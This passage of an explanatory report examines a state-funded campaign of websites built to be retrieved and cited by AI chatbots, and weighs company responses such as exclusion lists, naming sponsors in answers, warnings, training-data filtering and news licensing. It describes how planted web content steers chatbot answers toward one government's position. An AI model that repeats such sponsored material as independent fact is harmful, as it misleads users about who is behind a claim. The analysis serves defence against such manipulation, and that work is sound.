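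A national poll would probably not detect the campaign's effect. The United States has about 270 million adults, so changing the result by one percentage point means changing about 2.7 million minds. Suppose SparkFire texted 10 million people and, at the high end of typical response rates, had long conversations with 200,000 of them. Even if all 200,000 had switched from an unfavorable view to a favorable one, the national figure would have moved by less than a tenth of a point. The videos and advertising could have reached many more people, but each contact was much briefer.

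As with the texts, a randomised test of the advertising would reveal more. Parscale's team could have run ads in only half of the country's local media markets and polled people in both halves. That wouldn't work for the websites, because a chatbot can retrieve the same page for users in both halves.

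## What have AI companies done about it, and what could they do?

AI companies have said very little about the Parscale campaign, and none appears to have announced a measure aimed at it. They have several options, all with drawbacks. In the one published test of excluding state propaganda sites from Claude's searches, the sites almost disappeared but the answers did not clearly improve.

### What the companies have said

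Anthropic told the Washington Examiner in March 2026 that it regularly reviews cases in which Claude presents low-quality sources and tries to make such cases rarer. The Examiner's article doesn't report whether Anthropic considers the Parscale websites low-quality. Google declined to comment, and OpenAI did not respond.

Perplexity told Drop Site that users can follow its links and judge for themselves, but did not promise to treat the sites differently. Microsoft, whose Copilot also cited the sites, does not appear to have commented publicly.

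An earlier attempt to get answers also mostly failed. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Clock Tower X allegedly hired by Israeli government to create 'pro-Israel' content*, the organisation wrote to OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, TikTok, Market Brew and Havas in October 2025, and only TikTok replied. The other companies' silence means little, because the question was about AI tools manipulating online content, not about online content being used to influence chatbots.

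### Why rules against misuse don't fit

AI companies have acted against influence operations run by users of their products. In October 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation whose members had logged in to ChatGPT through virtual private networks and asked for social media posts, mostly in English, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. OpenAI also stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Фальшивые журналисты и подставной исследовательский центр* (2026).

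An AI company's usage rules are terms that its users accept, so they don't obviously cover someone who only writes web pages. Clock Tower X, for example, doesn't need an OpenAI account to publish an article on Allyvia. OpenAI's rules could apply if Parscale's staff had used ChatGPT to write the articles, but nobody has published evidence of that. An AI company would have a better case against the Hanover Institute, whose reports are very probably AI-written, if it could show that its own model wrote them.

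Search engines are a closer precedent. They have long set rules for websites and demoted those that break them, and AI companies could do the same for pages their chatbots retrieve. Stouffer describes the work as making pages well structured and well sourced, which no sensible rule would forbid. A rule that the Parscale websites broke would have to cover something else, such as how clearly they name their sponsor.

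### Ranking by reputation

A search system can give more weight to a website's reputation and less to how closely a page matches the question. In the earlier invented example about a missile project, reputation would have to make up about 47% of the score, instead of 30%, for the established news site to rank first. But the user would then get an article that mentions the project only once.

This approach also hurts honest newcomers, such as a specialist who starts a careful website about missile defence. Reputation can also be faked. The International Burke Institute, which appears to be at the center of the Russian operation, listed as affiliates at least three current or former CFR experts, none of whom had heard of it.

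### Excluding listed sites

Excluding sites is technically easy. GDI proposes a regularly updated list of sites linked to hostile states. It has compiled similar lists for advertising companies, so it has a stake in the proposal.

GDI tested this by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and comparing 34 pairs of answers, with and without the list. The sites turned up in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. But Claude agreed with the disputed claim about as often either way, in ten answers under one condition and 13 under the other. With so few answers, the test could easily have missed a change of ten percentage points. A claim can also still appear in the search results if unlisted sites repeat it, and GDI itself calls the list only a partial solution.

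Lists also lag behind new websites. Hanover appeared in the summer of 2026, and in September *Israel Is Funding AI Chatbot Propaganda* (Thakker, 2026) described another Israeli-funded site that seemed designed for chatbots. A company could find such sites faster by checking the Justice Department's file of foreign agents. But if it excluded every site it found there, it would put agents who register at a disadvantage to those who don't.

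### Naming the sponsor

A chatbot could instead keep the page and tell the user who paid for it. The search system would read the whole page, find the disclosure, and attach the sponsor's name to every passage it passes to the model. The model's instructions would then require it to name the sponsor whenever it used one of those passages.

This should be fairly easy for the Parscale websites, because software can search for the standard wording of the label US law requires. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini have identified Israel's role when asked about Paxpoint by name, so the models can use the information when they have it.

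The name needs to be in the answer itself, not just beside a link. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, and only one produced citations. A label attached to links would not cover what Claude took from the other.

The main weakness is that sites that hide their sponsor, such as those in the Pravda network, have no label to find, so someone at the AI company would have to research who runs them. Users might also assume that every unlabelled source is independent.

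### Warning or declining

When every source for a claim leads back to one sponsor, a chatbot can warn the user or decline to answer. Claude did this well when GDI asked it about Volnoye. A chatbot can do this reliably only if its search system recognises websites with the same owner. Otherwise Allyvia, Econora and Innovascope could look like three independent sources that agree.

Too many warnings would also be a problem. Suppose one answer in 200 depends on a single sponsor, and a system flags 90% of those answers but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would give about 11 false warnings for every correct one, and users would soon stop reading them. Declining to answer is worse than giving a warning when the sponsored page is accurate and nobody else has covered the subject.

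### Filtering training data

AI companies can drop the Parscale websites from training data by deleting every page whose address is on a list. They would have to do this themselves. The web archive Common Crawl says it follows website owners' instructions not to copy their pages and responds to their removal requests, but Parscale's team wants its pages copied.

The filter would take little effort, but it would miss copies and rewritten versions on other sites, which is how most of the Chinese state's wording reached the training data that Waight and colleagues studied. Chatbots could also still retrieve the campaign's material when they search the web, which is the more likely way for it to reach their answers. A model that had learned nothing about a government's arguments would be worse at explaining them, even to someone who wanted to rebut them.

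### Paying for news

Licensing deals with news outlets would give chatbots better sources. CyberScoop's *The quiet way AI normalizes foreign influence* argues that chatbots pick sources by availability rather than credibility, and that credible American outlets are negotiating deals one by one or suing. The claim about how chatbots pick sources is too sweeping, since ChatGPT drew mostly on established news organisations in the IPPR's British study, but access clearly matters.

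Content licensing deals are expensive. Reddit's agreements with OpenAI and Google were reportedly worth $60 million to $70 million each (Klonick and DiResta, *Invisible Source Skew*, Lawfare, 2026), more than Israel's whole contract with Clock Tower X. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) warns that the prices and terms companies are setting now will be hard to change later.

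Paying publishers also doesn't guarantee that AI companies will use their material well. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News*, an older test, found that chatbots could cite publishers inaccurately even when the publishers had deals with the AI companies. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, objects that AI companies are signing deals with left-wing publishers and seem to favor them in answers. Licensing would help least with narrow questions that no newspaper has covered.

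### One question under different rules

The answers below are invented variations on Perplexity's one-word "Yes" to Drop Site's question about military cooperation with Israel. They show what each rule would change.

| Rule | What the user might read | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither exclusion nor labelling | "Yes. It strengthens American security and supports jobs." Source: allyvia.org | The user can't see that Israel paid for the source |
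| Exclusion | "Yes. It strengthens American security and supports jobs." Source: an American think tank | The answer is just as one-sided, and the think tank may have interested donors |
| Label beside the link | "Yes. It strengthens American security and supports jobs." Source: allyvia.org, funded by Israel's government | The chatbot still endorses the claim |
| Sponsor named in the text | "Israel's government argues, on a website it funds, that it strengthens American security and supports jobs. Critics point to the cost of aid and the risk of being drawn into wars." | The answer is longer, and the critics' case needs sources too |

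If Perplexity excluded Israel's page, its answer might still repeat Israel's argument, because many other people make it. Naming the sponsor in the text does more, because it presents the argument as an interested party's claim rather than a verdict. Perplexity could also improve the answer without any rule about governments, by not giving one-word verdicts on disputed political questions.

### The companies' own choices

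All of these defences give AI companies more say over what people read. Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, and Renée DiResta, who studies online influence at Georgetown, argue that the companies already have a great deal of say. Klonick and DiResta use the term "invisible source skew" for the way routine product decisions change which sources people get, in ways that no one outside the company can see or contest.

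Their best example is Reddit. The analytics company Promptwatch found that Reddit averaged 3.83% of ChatGPT's search citations until 7 August 2026. The next day ChatGPT changed how it sends out search queries, and by mid-August Reddit's average was 0.52%, a fall of 86%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why. A similar fall in September 2025 had cut Reddit's share price by more than 10%.

Sources can also go out of date unnoticed. Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by xAI's software, apparently stopped updating its articles on 24 April 2026, but one analysis estimated that AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times. A related concern is that companies are buying private records as training data, which nobody else can examine. Google bid $10 million for the internal data of Spirit Airlines, a bankrupt American carrier, including about 100 million emails.

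Klonick and DiResta don't discuss Parscale, but their argument suggests that his campaign is relatively small. Nothing published suggests that his websites have ever had a share of citations close to what Reddit lost in a few days. Chatbots also differ a lot in the sources they use. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced five models' searches about the 2026 Senate races and found that Grok favored the New York Times while Claude relied on Wikipedia.

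The argument is a better case for openness than for taking no action against the Parscale websites. A company that secretly excluded them would add one more hidden decision. It could instead publish a list of the sites it excludes, give a reason for each entry and let the owners appeal. However, propagandists could also use a published list to see when they need a new web address.

### Who should decide, and would one rule fit every state?

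Governments could decide which sites to list, as they do with sanctions. A sanctions list is public and has legal force, but it reflects a country's alliances, so an American list would probably include Russian sites and leave out Israeli ones. Officials may also want to protect themselves. Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after their chatbots allegedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*.

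In May 2026, members of Congress asked AI companies whether they would label political content with its sources and publish audits of answers about candidates (Office of Rep. Lawler, *Joint Letter to AI Companies on Election*, 2026). Asking for disclosure gives officials much less power over the answers than a list of banned sites would.

Outside experts also overlook some sources. Siskind's list of state-aligned outlets includes no Israeli ones. If an AI company had used it as an exclusion list in autumn 2025, the company would have excluded Al Jazeera but nothing that Clock Tower X published.

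Excluding every government-funded site would treat states alike, but it would remove far too much, including the BBC and the Congressional Research Service. It would also remove foreign ministries' statements, which people need in order to know a government's position.

A rule about sites' conduct is easier to apply evenly. A chatbot could use any government's pages but would have to name the government, and a company could exclude sites that hide their sponsor or repeatedly invent facts. Israel could still argue its case on Allyvia, as Qatar could on Al Jazeera, though the chatbot's label should distinguish a publicly funded broadcaster from a site that publishes on a government's behalf. This rule would hurt the Pravda network much more than Israel, because the network's sites pose as ordinary news outlets.

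Companies could check their own fairness by asking how they would treat a similar website from another country. Suppose a site argued for closer American cooperation with Russia, and a line at the bottom said that a contractor distributed it on behalf of the Russian state. A company that would exclude that site but keep the Israeli one should be able to show evidence of a relevant difference other than which government is paying, such as a record of false claims.
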